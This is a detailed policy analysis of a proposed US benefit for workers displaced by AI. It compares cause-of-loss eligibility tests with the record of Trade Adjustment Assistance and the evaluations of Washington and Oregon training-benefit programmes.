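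The evidence on graduates conflicts. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment was 5 percentage points lower and earnings were 13% lower for new graduates whose majors were most exposed to AI. But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's household survey and found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, compared with older graduates or with young workers who had no degree, even after counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because the Census paper compares graduates by how exposed their major is and attributes part of the fall in earnings to graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors, who count as employed.

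Kaymak's result poses the biggest problem for a retraining benefit tied to AI job losses. If AI mainly makes it harder to find a new job, why workers lost their last job is a poor guide to whether they need a new occupation. A bookkeeper whose employer closed for reasons unrelated to AI may face the same shortage of openings as one whose employer bought accounting software.

### Four hard cases

Take a call center with 100 agents. The company installs an AI system and then dismisses some of them, which is as close to a clear case of replacement as a benefits office is likely to see. Suppose, though, that the number of calls has also fallen by 20%, and that the AI system handles 30% of the calls that remain. The company now needs 56 agents:

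100 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 56

In total, 44 people lose their jobs. If the drop in calls is counted first, it accounts for 20 of the losses and AI for 24. If AI is counted first, it accounts for 30 and the drop in calls for 14. Both calculations are correct, but neither shows which agents lost their jobs to AI. An agency could accept all 44 agents because AI contributed, or it could require AI to be the main reason, which would leave each agent to argue over how to divide the losses.

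An event planner might lose a job because the employer cuts the marketing budget to pay for AI computing, even though no software does the planner's work. The job would still exist without the spending on AI, so in one sense AI caused the loss. But a company buying AI systems could describe almost any saving as a way to pay for them. If other employers are still hiring event planners, this worker needs a few months of ordinary benefits and has little reason to retrain.

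A translator may find it much harder to prove that AI caused a layoff if the employer doesn't use AI. A small agency might lay off a translator because its clients moved to a competitor that translates by machine at a fraction of the price. The owner could truthfully answer no when asked on New York's form whether automation was a reason, because the agency automated nothing. The translator would then need evidence about the competitor's technology and why the clients left. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme for workers hurt by imports, had to trace similar losses, but governments at least keep records of goods that cross a border.

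Any test that starts from a lost job would exclude graduates who never get hired, however generously an agency applied it. Yet much of the evidence on AI and employment concerns people in roughly their position. If an employer that used to hire ten junior analysts a year now hires four, six people miss out on jobs they would have had, but hundreds applied and nobody can identify the six.

### Why have a cause test at all

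Limiting the extra weeks to workers who lost their jobs to AI reduces the cost. At the current rate, close to 2 million people a year use up their regular benefits, more than ten times the number of job cuts that employers have attributed to AI in 2026. Not everyone in either group would want to retrain, and employers' figures probably miss many losses, but offering the extra weeks to people regardless of why they lost their jobs would cost far more.

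Limiting the benefits to people who lost jobs to AI also fits the way Wyden proposes to fund them. A tax on data centers is easier to defend if the industry is paying for some of the damage its products do. If the same tax supported a cook whose restaurant had closed, the industry could fairly ask why it should pay. The tax would also loosely match the job losses, since a company whose AI products replaced more workers would probably need more computing, but it falls on data centers whatever people use them for.

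The Economic Policy Institute takes the opposite view. In its October brief, Mary Beech argues that Congress should strengthen the safety net however many people AI displaces, by paying higher benefits for longer and making more workers eligible. Workers who lose their jobs need to pay the rent whatever the reason. Beech also lists problems a separate AI programme would face: setting eligibility criteria, deciding who does what, finding enough money and staff, and persuading Congress to renew it.

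If an agency has to investigate whether AI caused each job loss, it will pay people later. Some claimants will put off starting a course until they know the result, and others will give up. Workers from large companies with a formal layoff notice will have better evidence than workers from small ones, so the money may go to people who were already better placed.

A weakness of universal help is that it would also pay to retrain people who could soon find similar work. The training requirement would deter some of them, because a long course on partial pay is unattractive to someone with a good job offer. But the government would still be paying for some people to take courses they would have taken without its help.

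### Ways to avoid individual proof

Congress could have the Department of Labor list the occupations that AI is displacing, so that workers from those occupations would not have to prove anything about their employers' motives. Such a list could draw on existing data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) group occupations by their exposure to AI, and California's benefits agency, the EDD, plans to combine such measures with its own employment data, according to its *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories*.

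But a job can be exposed to AI without being lost to it. The bureau warns that its categories do not separate jobs that AI takes over from jobs that it assists, and that they should not be read as forecasts of worker replacement, TechInformed reports. The spread of AI can also create work in an occupation. The bureau expects employment of data scientists to grow by 35% over ten years, partly because of demand for AI systems.

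A 2025 Senate bill, the *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, would produce a list closer to one that could determine who gets benefits. Every two years, the Secretary of Labor would name at least 15 occupations after considering how far AI might displace workers in them or create shortages. The list is meant to track how workers move between occupations, and the bill mentions policy on training and adjustment assistance as a use for the data. To use the list for deciding eligibility, the Labor Department would have to remove occupations that are short of workers. It would also have to update the list more often than every two years, or people in fast-shrinking occupations could reach the end of their claims before their occupation was added.

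Any list of eligible occupations will cover some workers who didn't lose their jobs to AI and exclude some who did. A list that includes translators but not receptionists would cover a translator whose employer went bankrupt because of fraud, though that may not matter much if translation jobs are scarce. It would exclude a receptionist at a translation agency that closed because of AI.

A presumption in the worker's favor would lessen those errors. If a claimant met a simple condition, such as working in a listed occupation or having a layoff notice that mentioned automation, the agency would treat the job as lost to AI unless someone showed that AI had nothing to do with the loss. This would put the burden of proof on the employer, who knows far more about the layoff decision than the worker does.

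Employers would have a reason to deny that AI was involved if the state charged transition wages to their tax accounts, as it does with regular benefits. They would have no such reason if a federal fund paid, and many would say whatever helped their former staff. AI could then go from appearing on none of New York's layoff notices to appearing on a large share of them, because citing it would get the laid-off workers 26 weeks of income.

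Congress could also base eligibility on a worker's job prospects instead of the cause of the job loss. States can already consider those prospects when they approve training. An agency could use its own records to check how long recent claimants from the same occupation took to find work.

The table applies each rule to the four cases.

| | Employer must cite AI | Agency must find that AI contributed | Occupation must be on a list | Openings must be scarce |
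|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call center agent | If the employer admits it | Yes | If listed | If few centers are hiring |
| Event planner | If the employer says so | Arguably | Probably not | No |
| Translator | No | Only with evidence about the rival | If listed | Yes |
| Graduate | No | No | No | No, without a past claim |

A test based on job prospects gives the most sensible results for the translator and the event planner, and would also help the bookkeeper whose employer closed for ordinary reasons. It would cost more than a narrow test of what caused the job loss, and some of the money would go to workers whose occupations were shrinking for reasons unrelated to AI. The graduate would still need a separate payment, such as the bill's jobseeker allowance, with a right to move from it into paid training.

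## Trade Adjustment Assistance, the closest federal precedent

Congress has already tried something close to transition wages. Trade Adjustment Assistance gave extra income to workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition, and paid for their retraining. In the programme's later years, workers generally had to be in training to receive the income, unless they had a waiver.

Trade Adjustment Assistance grew out of a 1954 proposal by David McDonald, president of the United Steelworkers, to help workers who lost their jobs to imports, which a presidential commission rejected by 16 votes to 1 (Leibenluft, 2026, *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*). John F. Kennedy took up the idea as a senator, and it became law in 1962, during his presidency, as part of a bargain over lower tariffs. Together with unemployment insurance, the programme could pay up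 to 75% of a worker's former wage for a year, and then for another 26 weeks if the worker was in training. The October bill also offers 26 extra weeks. Far more workers received payments than took courses, so Congress later tied the two more closely.

### From petition to certificate

Workers applied as a group. Three or more people from the same workplace could send a petition to the U.S. Department of Labor within a year of losing their jobs. Their employer, their union or a state agency could also file for them.

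A supervisor in Washington gave each petition to an investigator, who could subpoena confidential records from the company. The investigator had to decide whether foreign competition had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022). In the later years of the programme, a case qualified if imports had reduced the company's sales, the company had moved production abroad, or it was a supplier or customer of another company in one of those positions (Hyman, *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, 2018).

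If the investigator approved the petition, the certificate covered everyone who lost a job at that workplace from up to a year before the petition until two years after the decision. Individual workers did not have to prove anything about their own jobs. In the example of the call center that cut 44 of its 100 agents, partly because of AI and partly because calls had fallen, a similar rule would cover all 44 if AI contributed importantly to the layoffs. Nobody would have to determine how many jobs were lost to each cause.

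Employers had little reason to oppose a petition, because the federal government paid for the benefits and a certificate didn't raise a company's payroll taxes. Between 1974 and 2016, companies filed 36% of the petitions, groups of workers filed 38%, and unions and state career centers filed 13% each. Approval rates were 22 percentage points higher for companies' petitions than for those from career centers. Paying transition wages from a federal fund could win the same cooperation from employers.

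But a company may also cut more jobs if it knows the government will support the workers it lays off. Hyman thought this likely enough to exclude workers who lost their jobs after the decision on their petition.

### Up to 130 weeks of income

A certified worker applied to the state for benefits. Regular unemployment insurance came first, followed by a trade readjustment allowance of the same weekly amount. The Congressional Research Service (2021) describes the stages under the rules that Congress passed in 2015:

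| Stage | Weeks | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Regular benefits, then basic allowance | 52 in total | Training, or a waiver, for the allowance |
| Additional allowance | Up to 65 | Training, with no waivers |
| Completion allowance | Up to 13 | The worker will finish the course in that time |

The basic allowance lasted longer for workers whose state benefits were shorter. A worker in Florida with 12 weeks of regular benefits could draw the allowance for 40 weeks, while a worker in New Jersey with 26 weeks of regular benefits could draw it for 26. Both could then continue to the same maximum of 130 weeks. If transition wages last 26 weeks, as reported, and regular benefits stay as they are today, the Florida worker would get 38 weeks in total and the New Jersey worker 52.

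However, the allowance did not raise low weekly payments. Over 130 weeks, the worker in the earlier comparison would have received $35,750 in Florida, at $275 a week, and $117,000 in New Jersey, at $900 a week.

Under the 2015 rules, workers had to enroll in training within 26 weeks of the layoff or the certificate, whichever came later. The 2002 rules allowed 16 weeks after the layoff or 8 after the certificate. Under the U.S. Code's *Qualifying requirements for workers*, workers who failed to start a course, or who dropped out without good cause, lost the allowance until they began or resumed training. States could waive the training requirement during the basic stage, for example if a worker was in poor health or no suitable course was available.

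Congress funded the programme through mandatory appropriations, which were about $634 million for fiscal 2021. It capped spending on training and related services at $450 million a year but put no cap on income support, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers and the TAA Reauthorization Act of 2015* (2019). In a year of heavy layoffs, a state could therefore run short of money for courses while still having enough for workers' living costs. The average worker in training received about $13,000 in training benefits and $23,000 in income support, according to figures in the Department of Labor's *TAA Termination Impacts* (2025).

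### How the cause test changed with the politics

Workers originally had to show that imports were the major cause of their job loss and that trade agreements had caused the increase in imports. This test was so strict that for more than six years the government rejected every petition, 26 in all. The first approvals came in November 1969, after the tariff commission, which then decided the cases, began to read the law less strictly.

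In 1973, President Nixon proposed shrinking the programme and eventually replacing it with better unemployment benefits for everyone. Congress instead loosened the eligibility test in 1974 and set a 60-day limit for decisions. The government certified 1.3 million workers as eligible between 1975 and 1981.

Approvals fell again under President Reagan, whose administration judged claims more strictly. The approval rate dropped from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in 1981 and 1982. Applications also fell sharply, although imports were still putting people out of work. One expert quoted by Leibenluft thought many workers believed the programme no longer existed. Approvals for an AI benefit could swing in the same way if its law let each administration decide what "displaced by AI" means.

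The programme also excluded service workers for most of its history. Congress made them eligible in 2009 as part of the programme's largest expansion since the 1970s, and the government certified about 280,000 workers in fiscal 2010.

### The lapse and the present status

The 2015 law had an end date, and a narrower version of the program took effect on 1 July 2021. It excluded new groups of service workers. Production workers whose jobs had moved abroad mostly qualified only if the jobs went to a country with a U.S. free trade agreement, which ruled out China. The cap on training money fell to $220 million.

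A year later the programme stopped accepting new workers. Even some workers with certificates, including about 1,925 employees of the appliance maker Electrolux in Tennessee, got nothing because they still had their jobs on 1 July 2022.

The Department of Labor still has no authority to decide petitions, and it closed its online filing system in May 2025. Workers who were certified and laid off by the end of June 2022 may still receive benefits. The programme had 3,110 participants left in September 2023, and Congress was still funding benefits for earlier participants in late 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The Trump administration has proposed closing the programme altogether.

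Petitions kept arriving anyway, and by 3 March 2025, 1,147 were pending, covering 192,296 workers by the petitioners' own estimates. Some concerned factories, and others concerned staff at Google, Intuit, Visa and the call center company Teleperformance. Many of these people do the kind of office work that AI can now do, and the 2021 rules would have excluded them as service workers.

Three of the October bill's four sponsors, Wyden, Schumer and Warren, also sponsored the U.S. Senate's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Reauthorization Act of 2025* (2025). That bill would restore the programme through 2031, according to the Office of Sen. John Fetterman's *Fetterman, Colleagues Push to Revive Successful Program and Defend American Workers* (2025). A House renewal bill with 29 sponsors, all Democrats, has been in the Ways and Means Committee since March 2026, according to LegiScan's *Trade Adjustment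 Assistance Modernization Act* (2026).

If Congress passed both Senate proposals and restored the 2015 Trade Adjustment Assistance rules, workers with similar job losses could get different amounts of help for no obvious reason. A call center agent whose job moved to Manila could receive up to 130 weeks of income support. A coworker whose job went to an AI system could receive 52 weeks, or more if the state had high unemployment.

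### How many workers the programme reached

Economists estimate that Chinese imports cost as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, Trade Adjustment Assistance covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. Leibenluft considers the fact that it reached so few workers enough to make the programme a failure, even if it helped those who took part.

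Many workers never applied for Trade Adjustment Assistance. The Progressive Policy Institute points out that they had to know it existed and then show that trade had contributed to their job loss.

Others qualified but didn't use the benefits. Hyman cites an estimate that 25% to 45% of eligible workers used them, while in the government's evaluation, about half received a significant service. Some of the rest had presumably found new jobs. Among participants in fiscal 2021, 95% received employment services and case management, but only 51% received training.

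The department typically took one or two months to decide on a petition, according to *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012). Yet workers often waited months or years between losing their jobs and getting help, partly because the department didn't start investigating until somebody filed. If a union filed a petition 11 months after a layoff and the department approved it two months later, a worker's 26 weeks of regular benefits would have run out about seven months before the decision.

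### The 2012 evaluation: participants and similar claimants

The most widely cited evaluation, which the Labor Department commissioned from the research firms Mathematica and Social Policy Research Associates, found that participants ended up worse off. The firms couldn't assign workers to the programme at random because everyone who qualified was entitled to the benefits.

Schochet and colleagues sampled Trade Adjustment Assistance participants from 26 randomly chosen states and looked for similar people who had claimed only unemployment insurance. Most of the workers had lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006. The comparison workers came from manufacturing and from the same local areas as the participants. The researchers matched people in the two groups who had similar propensity scores, which estimate how likely each person was to be a participant based on characteristics such as age, past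 earnings and time in the job. They interviewed 2,054 participants and 1,796 comparison workers about four years after their claims began.

| | Participants | Similar claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Received education or training | 66% | 27% |
| Average weeks in education or training | 49 | 6 |
| Gained a credential or degree | 51% | 21% |
| Weeks worked in the fourth year | 33 | 35 |

The programme clearly led people to train. But participants earned far less than the comparison group in the first two years, while many were on courses, and still earned about $3,300 less in the fourth year. Their total income was lower even counting the allowance. Only 37% of those who trained for an occupation were working in it.

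The evaluation estimated a net cost to society of $53,802 per participant, mainly because of lost earnings and spending on services. The estimate leaves out any benefit from making it easier to pass freer trade policies.

Among younger participants, the gap in employment was no longer statistically significant from the middle of the third year. Older participants had lower employment and earnings throughout, and they had fewer working years left to benefit from a course. As an alternative, the programme offered wage insurance payments to people aged 50 and over who took a lower-paid job.

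The allowance began only after regular benefits ended, which weakens the main comparison. Most participants had therefore been out of work for months, whereas the comparison group included people who had found jobs within weeks. The researchers also compared participants with claimants who had used up their benefits. In the last quarter of the study, participants were more likely than these claimants to be working and had similar earnings. This second comparison may overstate the programme's effect, because some participants probably used up their benefits only because they knew more money would follow. The true effect could lie between the two results.

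### Hyman's study: strict and lenient investigators

The economist Benjamin Hyman found a way to compare workers who hadn't chosen whether to be in the programme. Supervisors assigned petitions mainly by how busy each investigator was, and some investigators approved far more than others. Two groups of workers from the same industry could therefore have different chances of approval for a reason unrelated to them.

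Hyman measured each investigator's leniency as the share of their other petitions that they approved. Some investigators specialized in particular industries, so he compared petitions within an industry and adjusted for each investigator's experience of it. If one investigator's approval rate was 10 percentage points higher than another's, a worker's chance of approval was about 6 points higher. The effect of approval then follows from a simple division:

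effect of approval = difference in earnings ÷ difference in approval rate

Suppose workers with lenient investigators were 30 percentage points more likely to get approval and earned $15,000 more over ten years. The estimated effect of approval would be $15,000 ÷ 0.30, or $50,000. The method should find no effect on earnings before the layoff, and it found none.

The data came from Census Bureau records on about 300,000 workers in 24 states and the District of Columbia between 1990 and 2011. Approved workers lost roughly $10,000 in earnings during training, but ten years after the decision they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who were not approved. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from more time employed. In areas with high unemployment, approval also made workers more likely to move to another area or switch industries.

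The gains were largest soon after training and then shrank. By the tenth year, workers with and without approval had the same annual earnings. The gains lasted only in states where participants trained for longer than the median. Hyman thinks short courses taught skills that soon became obsolete. This evidence is weaker than the main result, because states with longer courses may have differed in other ways, but it matters for a benefit that lasts only 26 weeks.

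Hyman estimates a return to society as a whole of between 0% and 9.1% a year, depending on how much economic harm the taxes that fund the programme do. The estimate is 0% if each dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 75 cents, and 9.1% if it costs an extra 25 cents. The extra tax that workers paid on their higher earnings didn't cover what the government spent.

### Why the two studies disagree

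Hyman's findings weaken the argument, often made by supporters of the programme, that the 2012 study was too short. The Century Foundation argues that four years is a poor test when people can spend two of them in full-time training. That would be a good explanation if the benefits of training built up slowly, but in Hyman's data approved workers were already ahead by the third and fourth years, and the gap later closed.

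The different comparison groups are a more convincing explanation. People who join a programme after months without work may have problems that don't show up in data on their age or past earnings, such as skills that local employers no longer want. The 2012 study could match workers only on characteristics its researchers could observe. Hyman's method requires only that the two groups' petitions reached different investigators by chance, not that the workers made the same choices.

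Timing made the difference larger. Many trainees in the 2012 study finished their courses during the Great Recession, while most comparison workers had gone back to work before it began. Hyman's data cover two decades, including several good years for finding a job.

Hyman's result is more reliable on whether the programme helped than on how much. The $50,000 gain is an average for all approved workers, including those who never used the benefits, but the Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez's *Sánchez introduces bill to renew Trade Adjustment Assistance, help displaced workers* (2026) describes it as the gain for people who went through the programme. If only a quarter to a half of approved workers took part, and the others gained nothing, each participant would have gained between $100,000 and $200,000 over ten years. That is hard to believe for workers who had earned about $27,000 a year before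 losing their jobs. However, take-up may have been higher in Hyman's sample, which he limited to workers likely to train, and the gain per participant would then be smaller.

The sample also consisted mainly of people from stand-alone factories, often in rural areas, and excluded anyone who had earned more than $50,000 a year. It is therefore weak evidence on whether software developers or insurance analysts would gain from retraining.

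### What an AI benefit could copy or avoid

Trade Adjustment Assistance reached few workers and approved them inconsistently because officials had to decide whether trade had caused the job losses. Hyman's study relies on the fact that different officials gave similar workers different answers. Denying help may also have hurt the governing party. Leibenluft summarizes research on the 2004 election, which found that voters punished that party more for trade-related job losses in places where the government had denied more workers help.

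Group certificates are the part of the test most worth copying. An investigator with subpoena power could examine a company's AI contracts and staffing plans, which a laid-off worker can't see. But the three-worker minimum would exclude a translator who was the only person laid off, and freelancers would have no employer to investigate. The Century Foundation has proposed opening Trade Adjustment Assistance to people who lose jobs to automation, using a Labor Department list of affected occupations and information about the particular layoff, which would help some workers whom a petition would miss.

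Leibenluft recommends that any AI programme set a maximum number of days between a layoff and a decision. This is better than the 60-day limit of 1974, which started only when someone filed a petition. A state could also start the process itself when it receives a layoff notice. Leibenluft would make most of the help available to everyone who loses a job and add support for those who lose one to AI. One reason is that it would be perverse to treat a well-paid worker displaced by AI much better than a low-paid worker who lost a job for another reason.

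The training condition caused different problems. People had to choose a new occupation soon after losing the old one, when some were still in distress, and they lost earnings while they studied. Yet paying people without requiring training didn't work better. In the last quarter of the 2012 study, participants who had received only income support were still less likely to be working than similar claimants, while those who had trained were not. The researchers caution that the two groups of participants may already have differed before the program.

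The October bill looks weakest on course length. Participants in the 2012 study averaged 49 weeks of education or training, but a third did none, so those who trained must have averaged about 74 weeks. The bill's 52 weeks of combined benefits would cover only shorter courses, whose gains faded in Hyman's data. Congress could copy the later stages of the trade allowance, which went only to people still in training and, in the final 13 weeks, only to those about to finish.

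Trade Adjustment Assistance also covered tuition and living costs together, which the October bill's separate scholarship pilot would not guarantee.

A temporary programme has trouble keeping good staff. In the 1980s, states had to apply for administrative money every year and complained that they couldn't hire permanent counselors. Workers who start a two-year course also need to know that support will last until they finish. When Trade Adjustment Assistance lapsed in 2022, people already receiving benefits kept them. A law on transition wages would need the same protection if it had an end date.

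## State programmes that add weeks for people in training

The American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, the 2009 stimulus law passed during the Great Recession, offered states money to pay 26 more weeks of unemployment benefits to people in training. Claimants would not have to show that they had lost their jobs because of imports or any other particular cause. Washington State had created a similar benefit in 2000, and researchers there have since followed the earnings of about 30,000 people who used it. On average, those people earned less than similar claimants who didn't.

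### The 2009 offer

The Act set aside $7 billion for states that changed their unemployment insurance laws. According to Labor Department guidance in the Federal Register (2009), a state earned the first third of its share by counting workers' most recent wages when deciding whether they qualified. It earned the rest by adopting two of four options: the training benefit, benefits for people seeking only part-time work, benefits for people who leave a job for urgent family reasons, and allowances for dependants.

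Under the training option, a state had to pay at least 26 times the weekly benefit amount to claimants who had used up their regular benefits and were making satisfactory progress in approved training. The state could limit the benefit to people training for a high-demand occupation who had either come from a declining occupation or lost their jobs in a permanent cutback at their workplace.

Under this rule, the call center agent and the translator from the earlier cases could both qualify without any evidence about AI.

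The guidance also stopped states from reserving the benefit for courses leading to well-paid jobs, refusing it to people who had received it before, or making it depend on money that the legislature had to approve each year.

By May 2012, 39 states (counting the District of Columbia) had collected $4.4 billion in federal incentive payments, according to the National Employment Law Project's *Modernizing Unemployment Insurance* (2012). Fifteen of them passed new laws to pay extra benefits during training. Twelve states took no money. An evaluation for the federal government, summarized in the U.S. Department of Labor's *States' Decisions to Adopt Unemployment Compensation Provisions* (2016), concluded that the payments spurred states to change their laws.

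The federal money came only once, but the new benefits had to be permanent, ending only if the legislature repealed the law. Washington State's full payment was $146.6 million. The two-thirds tied to the options, about $98 million, would cover a little over nine years of the state's training benefits at their average cost in the late 2010s. After that, the state's own payroll taxes would have to fund them.

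Washington and Oregon still pay up to 26 extra weeks of benefits to people in training. Alabama pays 14 weeks of regular benefits and adds five for people in approved training, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. The total of 19 weeks is less than most states pay to people who aren't training.

### How Washington's Training Benefits work

Washington's programme resembles the reported design of transition wages. It pays up to 26 more weeks of benefits, at the same weekly rate as regular benefits, to people retraining for a new occupation. It doesn't pay for tuition or books.

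Four groups can apply, according to the Washington State Employment Security Department's *How Training Benefits work*:

- dislocated workers, whose employer laid them off permanently and who are unlikely to find the same type of work again
- people who earned less than $22.26 an hour on average, the limit for 2026
- people whose injury or disability prevents a return to their old type of work
- current National Guard members, and people honorably discharged from the Guard or the military within the past year

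Dislocated workers must come from a declining occupation. Each year the department drafts a list that classes occupations as in demand, not in demand or in balance, and local workforce councils adjust it for their area. The state therefore already has a list similar to one Congress could use for AI, but it measures demand for workers and doesn't record the reason for that demand.

Most applicants must apply within 90 days of opening their unemployment claim and enroll within 120 days. Since 2012, dislocated workers have had until the end of their benefit year, normally 12 months, and have been allowed to study part-time. These changes suit people who first try to find work in their old occupation. But *Net Impact Study for the Training Benefits Program 2002 through 2016* (Hernandez, Lee and Klein, 2021) reports that, according to officials, many claimants now apply just before the year ends,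 when they may have no regular benefits left.

A course must be vocational, lead to a high-demand occupation and appear on the state's list of approved providers. Training for self-employment doesn't qualify, but a degree can if it provides a licence, certificate or specific skills that the new job requires.

The department works out the payment with a formula, which appears in its *Training Benefits Information* (2026):

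training benefits = (52 × weekly benefit amount) − regular benefits paid

Someone who received 26 weeks of regular benefits can get 26 more, and someone who received only 20 can get 32, for a total of 52 weeks in both cases. Like the basic trade allowance, the formula gives more extra weeks to people whose regular benefits were shorter. A fixed 26 weeks of transition wages would not.

Applicants may wait up to 12 weeks for a decision. The department tells them to start school as planned while they wait, but also to keep looking for work and stay available for it. An applicant who turns down a suitable job to stay on the course loses all unemployment benefits, which is a difficult choice for someone who has just paid tuition. Decisions could easily take longer under a federal programme that also had to check whether AI caused the job loss.

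Once the department approves an application, the participant no longer has to look for work. The college reports on the participant's progress about every six weeks, according to Bellevue College's *Worker Retraining*.

### Oregon's looser rules, and two older tests of cause

Oregon also pays up to 26 more weeks, or until the course ends if that is sooner. According to the Oregon Employment Department's *Training Unemployment Insurance*, the state defines a dislocated worker as anyone it thinks unlikely to return to their previous industry or occupation, and people unemployed for eight weeks in a row may also qualify. Participants can attend a community college, vocational school or accredited university, but generally have to study full-time.

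The eight-week rule is an alternative to a test of why someone lost their job. A state already knows how long someone has been claiming benefits, so it doesn't need a list of occupations or evidence from the employer.

In about 2002, Oregon limited its extra weeks to workers who had lost their jobs because of high energy costs, drought, the indirect effects of foreign trade, or production moving to another state or territory, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Extensions and Special Programs*. Oregon's present description of the programme has no such list, and gives as an example an assembly line worker whose factory closed because of technological advances.

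Puerto Rico's law at that time came even closer to the October bill. It allowed extra weeks of benefits when technological progress had displaced a significant number of workers, or when an industry, establishment or occupation had permanently disappeared. The first condition required technology to be the cause of the job losses, but it applied to a whole situation, much as a trade certificate covered a whole workplace.

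### Few claimants take part

Washington State approved 1,755 people for training benefits in fiscal 2016 and 1,209 in fiscal 2019, according to the *2021 Training Benefits Program Report* (Glass, 2021). About 181,000 people claimed unemployment benefits in fiscal 2019, so fewer than one in 100 claimants were approved that year.

Strict rules and a difficult application probably limited use of the programme. It had enough money, since the legislature allowed up to $20 million a year and it paid out an average of $10.4 million. Officials turned down 65% of applications between 2016 and 2020, according to *ESD's administration of the Training Benefits Program complies with statute* (2022), an audit by the legislature's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Committee (JLARC). In 2016 the auditors had found that the form was longer than those of similar programmes in other states, and applicants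 found some questions confusing. The state made only minor changes to the form afterwards. The Workforce Training and Education Coordinating Board (2026) reported that the department released five videos in October 2026 explaining how to fill it in.

All employers share the part of the payroll tax that funds the benefits, so they had no more financial reason to oppose an application than under Trade Adjustment Assistance.

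Among the participants approved from 2015 to 2019, 18% had worked in office and administrative support and 13% in management. Their average age was 45, and more than two-thirds had some education beyond high school. They were not mainly factory workers, and they were probably more like the people AI might displace than those in Hyman's study were.

### What happened to participants' earnings

The main evaluation covers 30,164 people who entered the programme between 2002 and 2016. Hernandez and colleagues matched them with claimants who had similar characteristics and work histories but did not take part. They then compared how each group's earnings had changed:

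effect = (participants' earnings after − before) − (comparison group's earnings after − before)

If participants' annual earnings fell from $40,000 to $30,000 while the comparison group's fell from $40,000 to $35,000, the programme's estimated effect would be a $5,000 loss in annual earnings.

Over the first three years, participants earned about $40,000 less than the comparison group, roughly a year's pay. Most yearly cohorts eventually caught up, and after five years the typical cohort's earnings did not differ significantly from the comparison group's. But participants did not go on to earn more than the comparison group, so they did not make up the early loss. Over all the years of data, they earned an average of $3,621 a year less.

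These figures leave out the extra unemployment benefits, but adding them would not change the result, because the state paid about $7,100 per approved participant in fiscal 2019, less than a fifth of the $40,000. The estimates also include the about 15% of participants who never trained or claimed the extra money, so the average loss among those who did train was probably larger.

The researchers repeated the comparison using rejected applicants and got similar results. This is a useful check because those applicants had also wanted to retrain, but officials may have rejected some of them because their old occupation was still in demand, which could have made it easier for them to find work. JLARC says the analysis confirms that the programme itself caused the losses. I think that is too strong for a study that could not assign people at random, although an outside economist the auditors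 hired also had high confidence in its methods.

The employment results are less bleak. People who entered between 2002 and 2005 became more likely to have a job than similar claimants. Later entrants saw small, uneven gains that began in about the fourth year and did not make up for the time they had spent out of work. Those who entered in 2008 saw no gain.

The 2002 and 2003 entrants were also the only ones whose earnings clearly rose. Boeing had made large layoffs, and nearly half of these entrants had worked in aerospace, compared with about 3% in later years. The researchers think these workers probably took very technical courses that built on skills they already had. If so, their success is weak evidence of how retraining would work for someone entering an unrelated field.

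The legislature's auditors reviewed studies of similar programmes and concluded that participants generally lose earnings during training and don't make them up later, although training usually improves their chances of finding work. Senator Wyden's bill is meant to retrain workers for "higher-paying jobs", but higher pay is the result these programmes have most often failed to produce.

Washington State's wider training system had more effect on employment when the economy was weak and more effect on earnings when it was strong, according to the Workforce Training and Education Coordinating Board's *Net Impact Study* (2021). But most people who entered Training Benefits during the long expansion after 2010 still lost money.

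### The lock-in effect

Most of the $40,000 loss comes from the lock-in effect, which means that people are less likely to find a job while in training because they search less. Participants don't have to look for work, and many jobs would clash with their classes. Meanwhile, similar claimants are going back to work.

A simple example shows how long the loss can last. Two workers lose jobs that paid $800 a week, and each can draw $400 a week in benefits. One finds a job at $700 a week after 20 weeks. The other starts an 18-month course straight away, spends ten weeks looking for work afterwards, and gets a job at $800. By then, 88 weeks after the layoffs, the first worker has earned:

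68 × $700 = $47,600

The second worker has earned nothing but has drawn 52 weeks of benefits instead of 20, an extra $12,800. That leaves a gap of $34,800. At $100 a week, closing it takes nearly seven more years, and longer if the worker paid tuition.

The loss would be smaller if the first worker had taken 60 weeks to find a job instead of 20, because that worker would have earned only $19,600 by week 88. Kaymak finds that people in occupations exposed to AI are taking longer to find work, which strengthens the case for retraining them. The finding also suggests that a state should offer long courses to people whose search is going badly, rather than encourage everyone to enroll in the first weeks after a layoff.

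### Who gained

Younger and lower-paid participants did better. Those under 36 earned an average of $239 more a year than their peers, while those over 46 earned $16,508 less. Only one in ten of the older group were better off over time.

Hernandez and colleagues also estimated how much people could have earned in the year before entering the programme and still gained from it on average:

| Age | Gained on average if they had earned less than |
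|---|---|
| Under 36 | $40,000 |
| 36 to 46 | $30,000 |
| Over 46 | $17,000 |

The lock-in effect helps to explain the pattern. A low-paid worker gives up less by leaving work to study, and a young worker has more years to benefit from higher pay. In the example above, a 60-year-old might retire before closing the gap.

The worker earning $78,000 a year in the earlier comparison of Florida and New Jersey is well above the limit at any age, even allowing for inflation since the study. So are most software developers and many insurance analysts. On this evidence, a typical mid-career professional who loses a job to AI would lose money by retraining full-time. Workers may have other reasons to retrain, such as moving into a field with more secure jobs, but the researchers had no data on whether participants valued that enough to make up for the lost pay.

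These results also make the conflict with Hyman's study look smaller, because the workers in his sample had low earnings too. The trade programme's tuition payments and longer income support may also have let its participants take better courses.

Washington has not yet made major changes in response to these findings. In 2022 the auditors told the legislature to consider abolishing or changing the programme. In October 2025 the Employment Security Department asked training providers and others about two options, according to its *Employment Security Department training benefits program presentation* (2025). One was to accept that the programme helps people recover their old wages, and drop the aim of raising wages above that level. The other was to focus on lower-income workers and pay them for longer.

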